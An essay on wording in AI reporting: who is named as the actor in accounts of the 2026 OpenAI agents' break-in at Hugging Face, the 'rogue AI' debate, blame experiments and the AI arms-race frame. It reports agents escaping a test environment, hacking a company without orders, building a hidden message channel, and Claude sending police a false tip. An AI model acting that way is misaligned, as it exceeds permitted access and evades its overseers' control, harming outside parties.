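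Replacement words such as "preferred" and "broke" could cause disputes of their own, and nobody can taboo every word in a system card. Like the substitution test for euphemisms, rewriting can't reveal the tests that a company chose not to run. It is most useful when a claim reaches people who don't know what the word stands for, as in a press release or a speech to legislators. If the company has only compared people's preferences, it can honestly write the first version but not the third, whereas "more aligned" would have let it suggest both.

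## Who is said to have acted when an AI system does harm

A company can define every term it uses and still leave readers unsure who did what. In English, a writer can name whoever acted, name something else instead, or leave the actor out. After an accident involving an AI system, that choice may affect whether readers think first of the company, the software or nobody in particular.

### How a sentence gets an actor

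Suppose an engineer gives an AI agent more access than it needs, and the agent deletes 4,000 customer records. Each of the following sentences could be true.

| Sentence | Grammatical form | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| "An engineer gave the agent too much access, and it deleted 4,000 records." | Active, with two subjects | The engineer and the agent |
| "The agent deleted 4,000 records." | Active, with the machine as subject | The agent |
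| "4,000 records were deleted by the agent." | Passive with "by" | The agent |
| "4,000 records were deleted." | Passive without "by" | None |
| "4,000 records vanished." | Active, with a verb that needs no actor | None |
| "The deletion of 4,000 records caused delays." | Nominalisation | None |

A writer can use active verbs throughout an accident report and still omit every human being, though critics of evasive writing usually blame the passive. "The agent deleted 4,000 records" gives the same information as "4,000 records were deleted by the agent", and neither mentions the engineer.

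A nominalisation turns an action into a noun, such as "deletion", so the writer can leave out who acted. The writer can still name an actor with a possessive, but this can overstate that actor's role. "The company's deletion of 4,000 records" sounds like a management decision.

Writers also leave actors out for good reasons. They may not know who acted, or it may not matter to the reader.

### The Hugging Face break-in in different words

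In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when agents running on them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face blamed an AI agent system but said the model behind it was unknown. Hugging Face therefore had a good reason not to mention OpenAI.

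OpenAI (2026) named its own models in a notice on 21 July and gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on behalf of the state in a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Boone (2026) covered the lawsuit for the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. *An AI Security Facepalm*, by the research firm Forrester, discussed the break-in.

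These writers chose very different subjects and verbs for the same event.

| Source | Subject | Verb | Rest of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, title of the July notice | OpenAI and Hugging Face | partner to address | a security incident |
| Axios, headline | The breach | caused by | one of OpenAI's models |
| OpenAI, August account | OpenAI models | circumvented | controls |
| Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI agents | coordinated | a multi-day hack |
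| Boone | OpenAI's AI system | hacked into | another company "on its own" |
| California Attorney General | OpenAI's attack | lasted | roughly two and a half days |
| Forrester, title | OpenAI's evaluation | became | Hugging Face's incident |

The title of OpenAI's July notice is the least informative. "Partner" makes it sound as if the two companies had the same problem, and the only action the title mentions is the repair. The word "incident" isn't a sign of evasion by itself, since California Attorney General Bonta's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), announces a lawsuit over "Cybersecurity Incidents".

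The text of the notice is much more direct about the models, which are the subjects of one active verb after another, but it leaves out the people who acted. OpenAI wrote that its usual safeguards "were intentionally not enabled during this evaluation", without saying who decided this. By August, OpenAI had named itself as the actor, admitting that "we did not extend the powerful safeguards" of its public products to all internal evaluations.

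The August account still omits the actors from two headings, "A message board emerges" and "Message board is wiped and rebuilt". The board was a channel that the agents used to exchange messages. Agents created it, OpenAI's staff wiped it as a side effect of repairing the system, and agents then rebuilt it. The second heading therefore omits both OpenAI's staff and the agents. The text under the headings identifies both, but someone who read only the headings would not learn that OpenAI had wiped the board without understanding what it was.

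Wijk and colleagues mostly make the agents the subjects of their sentences, and write that the agents "believed" things and "reasoned" as well as acted. This is partly because their assignment was to find out how the agents behaved and why. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were outside their scope. They do write that OpenAI "started" the experiments, but the full title of their report calls the event "the OpenAI / Hugging Face hacking incident", which doesn't show who hacked whom.

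Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about what influenced their wording. They changed some of the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts. They also worried that the report might discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and admit that this affected some drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader who wants to draw inferences from the choice of a subject or verb can't tell which sentences OpenAI influenced.

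In California's complaint, the phrase "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" attributes the attack to the company, though in the sentence just before it the agents launch the attack. Bonta's lawyers dismiss talk of "rogue" systems as "science fiction fantasies", yet they also write that agents had "escaped" and that the models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions". They need to describe both the company and the models as acting because they argue that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. If the models could act only when told to, OpenAI would have had much less to guard against.

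A sentence can name the company responsible and still misdescribe what it did. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July 2026. Most readers would take this to mean that the public could use the model, but OpenAI described it as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release.

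### "Unintended model actions"

In October 2026, Anthropic published a report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described things its model Claude had done on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The title uses the noun "actions" with "model" as a modifier, so Claude isn't the subject of a verb. Boone reports that OpenAI's spokesman, answering the California lawsuit, referred to "misaligned model activity", which follows the same pattern.

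A plainer title would be "Claude did things on real websites that we had not intended". It means much the same and would probably worry readers more, so the original is a mild euphemism by the substitution test. The general phrase also covers very different acts. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

"Unintended" is a good word in one respect, because it denies that Anthropic wanted the actions without attributing any intention to Claude. But it leaves open whether anyone should have expected them. A driver who looks at a phone doesn't intend to crash, but we still blame the driver. Similarly, California's complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and doesn't depend on OpenAI having wanted it.

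Journalists tend to use livelier words. The Business Times's headline about Anthropic's report referred to "new AI misbehaviour", and *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) described OpenAI's agents as "behaving badly again". Both phrases make the AI sound like a naughty pupil and are no more informative than "unintended actions". "Claude sent the police a false tip" is better than either because it tells the reader who did what to whom, without making a claim about Claude's character.

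### The dispute over "rogue"

Much of the news coverage called the agents "rogue". In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) wrote that OpenAI had announced that two of its models "had gone rogue", though the word doesn't appear in OpenAI's notice. Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) applied it to the incident. By November the word had become contentious enough that CalMatters put it in quotation marks in the title *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

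*AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review column by Anika Collier Navaroli, cites the Associated Press's September 2026 warning to journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The AP said reporters should explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. Navaroli argues that when companies describe their products in human terms, they remove accountability for flaws that people designed into them, and that journalists who borrow the language add to the problem. The column itself refers to "OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face".

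The guidance, as Navaroli quotes it, is narrower than the column's argument. It rules out verbs of thinking and feeling, so it doesn't cover "hacked into", which describes what a system does. Two months later, Boone wrote for the Associated Press that the system had hacked another company "on its own", and made clear whose system it was. A reporter can therefore follow the guidance and still write that a machine acted without orders.

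Navaroli compares the agents to a young relative who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password and started playing a game. Nobody would write that the child had "escaped containment", so the joke is a fair criticism of overheated vocabulary. But the comparison also supports people who say the agents themselves acted. The child did connect without help, and saying so doesn't excuse the adults who were supposed to be watching.

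Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues most directly that calling agents "rogue" excuses companies, because the word implies that a system independently decided to do something prohibited. The essay concerns incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, in which agents had trouble with routine research tasks and got into outside databases. Higgins saw no sign that OpenAI had forbidden this, so in Higgins's view, blaming rogue agents excused the company's own failure to set limits.

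That argument doesn't apply well to the July break-in. OpenAI had not given the agents direct internet access, and it quotes written reasoning in which one agent called an action against Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized". Other agents declined to take part. Higgins also asserts that AI cannot take independent actions, but grants in the same essay that the agents acted in ways OpenAI didn't predict. Higgins may be right if "independent" means conscious or morally responsible, but the break-in is a counterexample if it means that no person chose the action.

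Some people think the bigger danger is playing such behaviour down. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications of the break-in, which it called the first publicly known case of an AI agent system designing and carrying out such an attack. Sentences that leave out the agents can also play down what happened. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" sounds like ordinary corporate crime, and "OpenAI's evaluation became Hugging Face's incident" sounds like a mix-up. Both omit the most alarming fact, that the agents did something nobody had told them to do. Such wording can therefore be a euphemism too, because it replaces a disturbing description with a more familiar one.

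Nobody directed the attack. This fact is alarming, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, which wrote in August of "dangerous actions that no human directed". People did direct the test, and they decided to run it without the usual safeguards. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, rejects the label "rogue AI" but still distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. This distinction resolves most of the dispute, because the two sides are largely answering different questions.

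Calling an AI system "rogue" conveys that nobody ordered its behaviour, which is true of what happened in July, but it also suggests that one bad system broke away from a sound arrangement. A bank that blames a "rogue trader" benefits from the same suggestion, even though the obvious question is why its controls failed. OpenAI undermined the suggestion in its own case when it reported in August that a training run had reinforced similar cheating and that this may have contributed to what the agents did. "Without orders" is more accurate than "rogue" because it conveys only that nobody ordered the behaviour.

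A sentence with the machine as its subject need not take blame away from the company, though the critics also assume it does. Blaming one party doesn't have to reduce the blame on another. In California's complaint, the more dangerous the agents appear, the worse OpenAI's decision to test them looks. Bonta told reporters that he would not accept passing the blame to machines, and that responsibility lay with the people who make and run them (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). He could say that and still describe what the machines did. Experiments could test whether ordinary readers draw the same conclusion.

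### Wording and blame in experiments

The clearest evidence that grammar affects blame comes from research on accidents that did not involve AI. Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky (2010), in *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, gave people a short account of a restaurant fire. In one version a diner, Mrs Smith, "toppled the candle", and in the other "the candle toppled". People who read the first version blamed her more and wanted her to pay 36 per cent more towards the damage. In another experiment, participants also learned how much an independent panel had blamed her, and the wording still affected how much they thought she should pay.

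Another experiment used a famous event, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. People who read that he tore the costume wanted him to pay about 53 per cent more in fines than people who read that the costume tore. The wording made a difference even for people who watched the video.

These results support the complaint about sentences with no actor, such as "safeguards were not enabled", but they are weaker evidence about the phrase "rogue agents". Fausey and Boroditsky compared a sentence that had a human actor with one that had none, and the candle involved could not plausibly be blamed. When an AI system does harm, the writer often chooses between naming a company and naming a machine as the actor, and readers may treat the machine as a second culprit or as the company's responsibility.

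Studies of human-like descriptions of AI have found less of an effect. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, surveyed 954 people about invented AI products. Some descriptions presented the product as something that thinks, communicates or acts for itself, and others avoided such human-like language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust a product with a human-like description. The result varied with the type of product and of human-like language, and age was the only demographic factor related to people's preferences.

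Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, measured a wider range of opinions among 815 Americans. Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of explanatory articles. The articles covered either large language models (the kind used in chatbots) or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products, and each set came in a human-like and a plain version. For example, one sentence stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version and "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain version. A fifth group read unedited articles warning of catastrophe from AI.

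The researchers reported their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how probable the observed data would be under two hypotheses, here that the wording has an effect and that it has none:

Bayes factor for an effect = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

The inverse of this ratio measures the evidence for no effect. If it is 5, the data were five times as probable without an effect as with one. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then put the chance of no effect at five in six, or about 83 per cent. Researchers usually treat a factor of less than 3 in either direction as inconclusive. An ordinary significance test can't distinguish evidence of no effect from inconclusive evidence, because a non-significant result may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small.

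When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between human-like and plain wording on 12 of the 13 measures, and was inconclusive on whether AI would match human teachers. The 12 included participants' rankings of how responsible the user, the developer and the AI system were for various harms, the measure closest to the "rogue" dispute. For the articles on language models alone, the evidence favoured no difference on seven measures and was inconclusive on five, including the responsibility of the user and of the AI system. There was weak evidence of an effect on the measure about teachers.

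The alarming articles made readers more negative about AI's overall impact on society (the Bayes factor for a change was about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (about 37). They didn't shift responsibility between developers and users. This group had only 97 people, and the analysis had no comparison group. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, which may account for some of that change, but the result on society is harder to explain away.

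Hou and colleagues also had participants describe a conversation with a chatbot, to test whether people pick up human-like wording from what they read. They report "strong evidence" that participants used more of it after reading the alarming articles, but the Bayes factor they give is only 2.67, and elsewhere they call a factor of 2.89 weak. Either the number or the label appears to be wrong, so this finding is best left aside.

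There was already reason to think that alarming articles would change readers' opinions. Risa Palm and colleagues (2025), in *Science Communication*, surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, some read one of similar length on its risks, and the rest saw only a definition of AI. Compared with those who saw only the definition, readers of the benefit article rated AI's future impact 0.40 points higher on a seven-point scale, and readers of the risk article rated it 0.80 points lower. The risk article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the benefit article did not reduce it.

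Palm and colleagues' two articles covered the same topics but gave different information. One promised teaching adapted to each student, and the other warned that students might no longer learn to write. Hou and colleagues tried to keep the information constant and change only the style. Together, the studies suggest that what an article reports about AI matters more to readers than whether its verbs make AI sound human.

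The study tested a single reading session, but small effects might add up with repetition, as they might with metaphors, or matter because millions of people read the same headlines. The participants had also met plenty of human-like language about AI before the study, and reading a few pages without it may not undo its influence. They had to pass a comprehension test on each article, whereas many people read only a headline. A Bayes factor that favours no effect is evidence against effects of the size the researchers assumed, so a much smaller effect could still exist.

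The experiment also used neutral explainers and asked about blame in separate scenarios, so it can't show whether a report of a particular break-in changes who gets blamed for it. Participants had to rank the culprits without ties, so they couldn't blame the developer and the AI system equally, or blame both more than before. A better test of the "rogue" dispute would describe one AI accident in several ways, with the company, its agents, "rogue agents" or nobody as the actor, and have people rate each party's blame separately.

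### Rewriting a headline

Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender (2026), in *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"*, propose ways to identify and replace human-like wording. In outline, their advice is:

- Replace words for thinking, feeling or communicating with a description of what the software does.
- Describe what people use a system for, instead of what it can do or wants to do.
- Make the people or organisations that build or use the system the subject, and the system their tool.

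One of Hou and colleagues' rewrites shows the advantage of the last rule. In their human-like version, recommendation systems "make predictions" about what you might want to buy. In the plain version, they are algorithms that companies "use to make predictions". The plain version is longer, but it makes clear that companies are the ones trying to sell something.

The CalMatters headline "California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack" is a harder case. We have to cut "rogue", and "agent" is suspect because it suggests something that acts. If we make OpenAI the user and the software its tool, we get "California is suing OpenAI for using AI models to hack another company". This is false, since OpenAI was using the models for a test and hadn't chosen the hacked company, Hugging Face, as a target.

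The headline "California is suing OpenAI over unauthorised access to another company's servers during a software test" would avoid the falsehood. But it reduces the break-in to a noun, "unauthorised access", with no actor, and many readers would assume that an employee did it. Critics of corporate language object to this kind of omission, which here results from removing the machine as an actor.

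A better wording is "California is suing OpenAI after its AI agents hacked another company without orders". This breaks the rules by describing software as acting, but English speakers also say that a flood destroyed a bridge without thinking that the flood had a plan. The sentence still identifies OpenAI as the defendant and the owner of the agents, and "without orders" keeps the accurate part of "rogue". A longer version could mention the missing safeguards.

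The rules work much better on a headline such as "AI decides who gets a loan". "Bank uses software to decide who gets a loan" is more accurate, because the bank chose to use the software for that. The rules work badly when a system does something nobody was using it to do.

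## What the arms-race frame assumes, and whether it fits

The arms-race frame presents AI development as a contest between rivals, usually the United States and China, that one of them will win. The actors it names are countries, although companies build most of the systems. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which said the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance". If the frame is right, going fast is prudent and slowing down alone is reckless. But the frame depends on several assumptions that come with the word "race" and that speakers seldom state.

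### Five assumptions

In full, the frame assumes that:

- the contest has named rivals, each acting as a single competitor
- the rivals want the same thing
- there is a finish line, so somebody can win
- whoever crosses it first gets a prize that lasts
- a country that slows down alone will lose, because its rival will keep going

A journalist who calls two product launches a race may mean only that the companies are competing, which doesn't require the last three assumptions. The assumptions matter when someone uses the race as a reason to do something, such as drop a safety rule or refuse to negotiate.

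In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the most demanding version of the arms-race frame and argue against it. In this version, the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least equals the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The winner gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. They think a race must have a goal of this sort, and that this is why nobody talks about a GDP race.

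### The definition in international relations

Political scientists use "arms race" more narrowly than politicians do. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. It requires two or more countries with roughly comparable power and closely linked foreign policies to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, in response to each other and not for domestic reasons. Military budgets normally grew by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 or 25.

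Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on power and policy, but finds that AI does not meet the one on spending. One estimate put American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget, so doubling it would have raised the budget by less than 1 per cent. The estimate is old, but in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre still put AI at only about 1 per cent of the budget.

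Spending is an awkward measure for AI, though. In an essay for the think tank CEPA, James Lewis points out that people could track earlier arms races by counting battleships or missiles, but AI has nothing as easy to count. Private investors also pay for most AI development. Scharre argues that including their money would raise the total but make the word "arms" less apt, since most of that money doesn't go into weapons. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), other scholars generally don't classify AI competition as a whole as an arms race either, but accept that it could include one in military applications.

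The definition is therefore a good reason to avoid "arms race" in a scholarly article, but it doesn't show that people who use the phrase are wrong about what to do. They could switch to "technology race", which Scharre thinks may well be accurate, and keep all five assumptions.

### When racing is rational

Even if two countries are rivals for the same prize, it doesn't follow that either should go as fast as it can. Suppose countries A and B each choose between developing AI carefully and racing. The table gives A's payoff, and B's is the mirror image. The numbers are invented, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same ones in the "no disaster" column of one of their illustrations.

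| | No disaster possible | 20% chance of disaster if anyone races | 20% if one races, 35% if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Only B races | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Both race | 1 | −1 | −2.5 |

If no disaster is possible, A should race whatever B does. Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. Game theorists say that racing dominates. B reasons the same way, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly what people have in mind when they say their country has no choice.

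Now suppose that racing by either country brings a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that lowers each country's payoff by 10, an expected loss of 2 each. A now does best by matching B. If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets −2 by being careful and −1 by racing.

The last column raises the chance of disaster to 35 per cent when both race, perhaps because neither leaves time for testing. The expected loss is then 3.5, so if B races, A gets −2.5 by racing and −2 by staying careful. Staying careful is better for A whatever B does. News reports could present all three situations as a race between the same two countries for the same prize.

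Whether care is the better choice for A depends on how much danger A adds by joining the race, so a higher risk of disaster isn't enough by itself. If the chance of disaster were 35 per cent no matter how many countries raced, A would still do better to race against a racing rival, with a payoff of −2.5 instead of −3.5.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, develops this point in a more elaborate model. Each player decides when to deploy AGI, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hits both players whoever causes it. Because a player loses the same amount whether it leads or follows, the loss doesn't affect the choice between the two. Players therefore deploy even when they expect to be worse off for it, and a larger catastrophe makes this more common. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region" and concludes that smaller disasters along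 the way wouldn't stop the race, but that making developers liable for the damage or having the winner share the prize could.

Tan contrasts this with a model that Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon published at the think tank RAND in 2025. In their model, mutual restraint is stable when the expected harm from AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The main difference is that the players in the RAND model can still choose whether to race, while in Tan's the rival is already racing and won't stop, which corresponds to the bottom two rows of the table. Saying that the race is "already under way" therefore rules out the outcome in which both countries are careful.

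### "Racing to the precipice"

The best-known model of an AI race is about how much safety the competitors will give up. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

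A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the result is simple:

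safety = range of capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1

The range of capability is how far the teams can differ in skill. If it is 1, a team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in skill. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each then chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

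Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk of disaster, which surprised the researchers. In the two-team example with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent, whether each team learns only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to skimp on safety.

This model assumes an AI race, so it can't show whether one exists. The teams can't drop out or agree to slow down, and the contest ends when the first team finishes. The model is more useful for showing which facts determine the danger. Public talk seems more likely to affect enmity than any of the others. A politician who says that a Chinese victory would be as bad as the end of civilisation is asking the audience to accept an enmity of 1.

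### Why speed can hurt the fastest

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that developing AI fast may be a mistake even for a selfish competitor who is sure to come first. She began with an ordinary arms race in which weapons cost one unit and whoever has more of them takes ten units from the other side. In that race, building is always the better choice. She then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both sides lose everything. Each side's best choice is then to do whatever the other side does.

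From Grace's numbers, we can calculate that building is the better choice whatever the other side does if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent. Between 45 and 90 per cent, it is better to match the other side, and above 90 per cent it is better not to build, whatever the other side does. These thresholds depend entirely on invented stakes, as Grace says of the whole exercise, but they show that "the other side is building" is a good reason to build only within a certain range of risk.

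In another of Grace's examples, one side invests everything in speed and nothing in safety, and AI without safety work has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. If the other side puts everything into safety, it gives up a 50 per cent chance of coming first, but the racer gets half the benefit of its safety work. In Grace's model the second side should still put everything into safety, because a fairly safe AI in a rival's hands is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe one. Most people would probably tell it to race. The model's answer depends on the racer using the safety research and on a rival's victory being tolerable.

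In a 2023 article for Time, Grace wrote that the winner of the race might be the AI itself, and compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Someone who sprints because a neighbour might sprint can drown everybody. Grace returned to the subject in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) because readers kept objecting that companies obviously were racing. Grace agreed that they were, but replied that people can race without being in a situation that rewards it, and compared this to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies could do the same, without knowing what was inside.

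### Whether the rivals share a goal and a finish line

According to *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), the United States and China aren't converging on the same path to AI leadership. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) suggests that the real contest is between companies, which compete for market share, and that people have projected it onto countries. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or telecommunications, that can make many economies richer at once. It argues that the arms-race metaphor is harmful for Britain or Vietnam because it makes AI policy look like a choice between two superpowers, when the useful question is which parts of the supply chain a country depends on.

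Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, at least judging by its public statements and actions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race "almost entirely" to people and organisations associated with the United States. They also see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a government that believed it was in a race for world domination would be unlikely to do.

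This evidence is suggestive, but a secret Chinese programme wouldn't show up in public statements. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that companies in a real race would be unlikely to release so many models for anyone to download. But a company that is behind may give its model away to gain ground on the leader.

Arbel and Tokson's main objection to the arms-race frame is that AI has no finish line. The space race had one in the Moon landing, but countries keep adding military AI capabilities, and whoever is ahead this year has to stay ahead next year. They argue that the only way to win for good would be to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. They say anyone who means that by "winning" should tell the public.

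Few people who hear "win the race" think of conquest. Speed can still matter in a race with no finish line. Commercial rivalry has none, yet companies gain or lose a great deal by being early.

### Whether a lead lasts

A lead is worth less if rivals can copy the leader's work. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Arbel and Tokson think the release itself revealed the most important fact, that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Companies also train models on the output of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

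Arbel and Tokson conclude from such cases that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. They acknowledge exceptions such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where countries have kept their lead for decades because the technology depends on factories and know-how that competitors can't download.

The objection works best against the idea of a permanent lead. A follower who is always four months behind is still behind, and four months might matter in a war or in finding flaws in another country's software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond by asking how large a lead a country needs to dominate another. If AI capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but there may be no level at which it could dominate a country one level behind. The follower could also sabotage the leader's data centres or steal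 its model, since they judge that no leading company could currently keep out a determined state.

### The case for the frame

Defenders of the frame can point out that the rivalry is real. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, traces the technological competition between the United States and China to their different preferences about how the world should be organised. On that account, it wouldn't end if people stopped calling it a race. The institute also contends that China has a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations, so attempts to tame the rivalry would hurt the United States more. If so, the assumption that China would race on if America slowed down would hold even after both had signed a treaty. But this is an argument for signing only agreements that each side can check. In the Council on Foreign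 Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the assumption "complete BS", but his bare assertion is no better supported than the claim he rejects.

Calling AI a general-purpose technology doesn't make the stakes small. Scharre's own article includes the best counterexample, the industrial revolution. In 1790 China produced about a third of the world's manufactured goods, and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe produced 62 per cent and China 6, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. The industrial revolution had no finish line, and its machines spread to other countries, but industrialising late was a catastrophe for much of the world. A defender of the arms-race frame can fairly ask why AI would do less harm to latecomers. But the comparison supports adopting AI more clearly than it supports rushing to develop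 it. Europe's advantage built up over a century of using the machines, and a few months' head start in inventing them would have made little difference.

The most serious argument for a lasting lead is that AI could improve itself. If AI systems do most of the work of designing better ones, the leading country may advance faster than others can copy it. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this may already be visible in coding agents' work at AI companies. Arbel and Tokson reply that technologies usually show diminishing returns and that progress would run into limits on chips, factories and electricity. By their account, China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. They expect a competitor to catch up once its own systems start improving themselves.

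That reply depends on how fast returns diminish, which nobody knows. If they diminish slowly, a lead of a few months at the right moment could become very large, and the frame would be close to correct about the prize. But the winner would still have to control what it had built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people are most likely to lose control of AI while it is improving explosively, and if they do, no country gets the prize. The assumption that returns diminish slowly therefore gives the strongest justification for the race, but it also means the race no longer belongs in the "no disaster" column.

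Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, answered this in 2024 by arguing that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety, while one that is level with its rival can't risk pausing. This is a good argument for having a lead, and it is why some people who fear AI still want their own side to be first. But the lead helps only if the leader slows down at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, and add that Aschenbrenner assumed China wouldn't attack first. They also point out that speed may increase the risk of nuclear war, for example if one side fears that the other's AI will soon be able to find its submarines. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, but in a crisis the fear alone might make a government act.

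### How belief in a race can start one

A security dilemma arises when one country's steps to protect itself make another less secure. The second country responds, and both may end up worse off although neither wanted a conflict. Scharre, who prefers this term to "arms race" for military AI, gives an example from the First World War. Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared France's work on poison gas, and both sides suffered more without gaining much advantage.

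Scharre cites Charles Glaser's point that making a rival less secure can deter an attack, and that arming may be rational even when the rival will arm in response. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether building up weapons tends to prevent wars or provoke them, and statistical studies have produced mixed results. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that arms races don't reliably lead to war, and that much depends on whether the two sides are really reacting to each other.

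Several critics say that talk of an AI race could create the race it describes. Arbel and Tokson first write that the metaphor "may" make itself true, but a few sentences later they say that it in effect "manufactures" a security dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how this could happen. A country that races gives its rival a reason to fear losing and convinces it that mutual restraint is impossible.

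The payoff table shows when this is plausible. With no disaster possible, A should race whatever it believes about B, so talk makes no difference. In the last column A should be careful whatever it believes. Belief matters in the middle column, where A wants to match B. If A thinks the chance that B will race is *q*, its expected payoffs are:

- careful: 3(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 3 − 5*q*
- racing: 2(1 − *q*) − *q* = 2 − 3*q*

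Racing is better for A once *q*, its estimate of the chance that B will race, is more than a half. If speeches and headlines raise that estimate from 40 to 60 per cent, A should start racing, even if B had no plans to race. B will then see A racing and do the same, and the people who predicted a race will seem to have been right.

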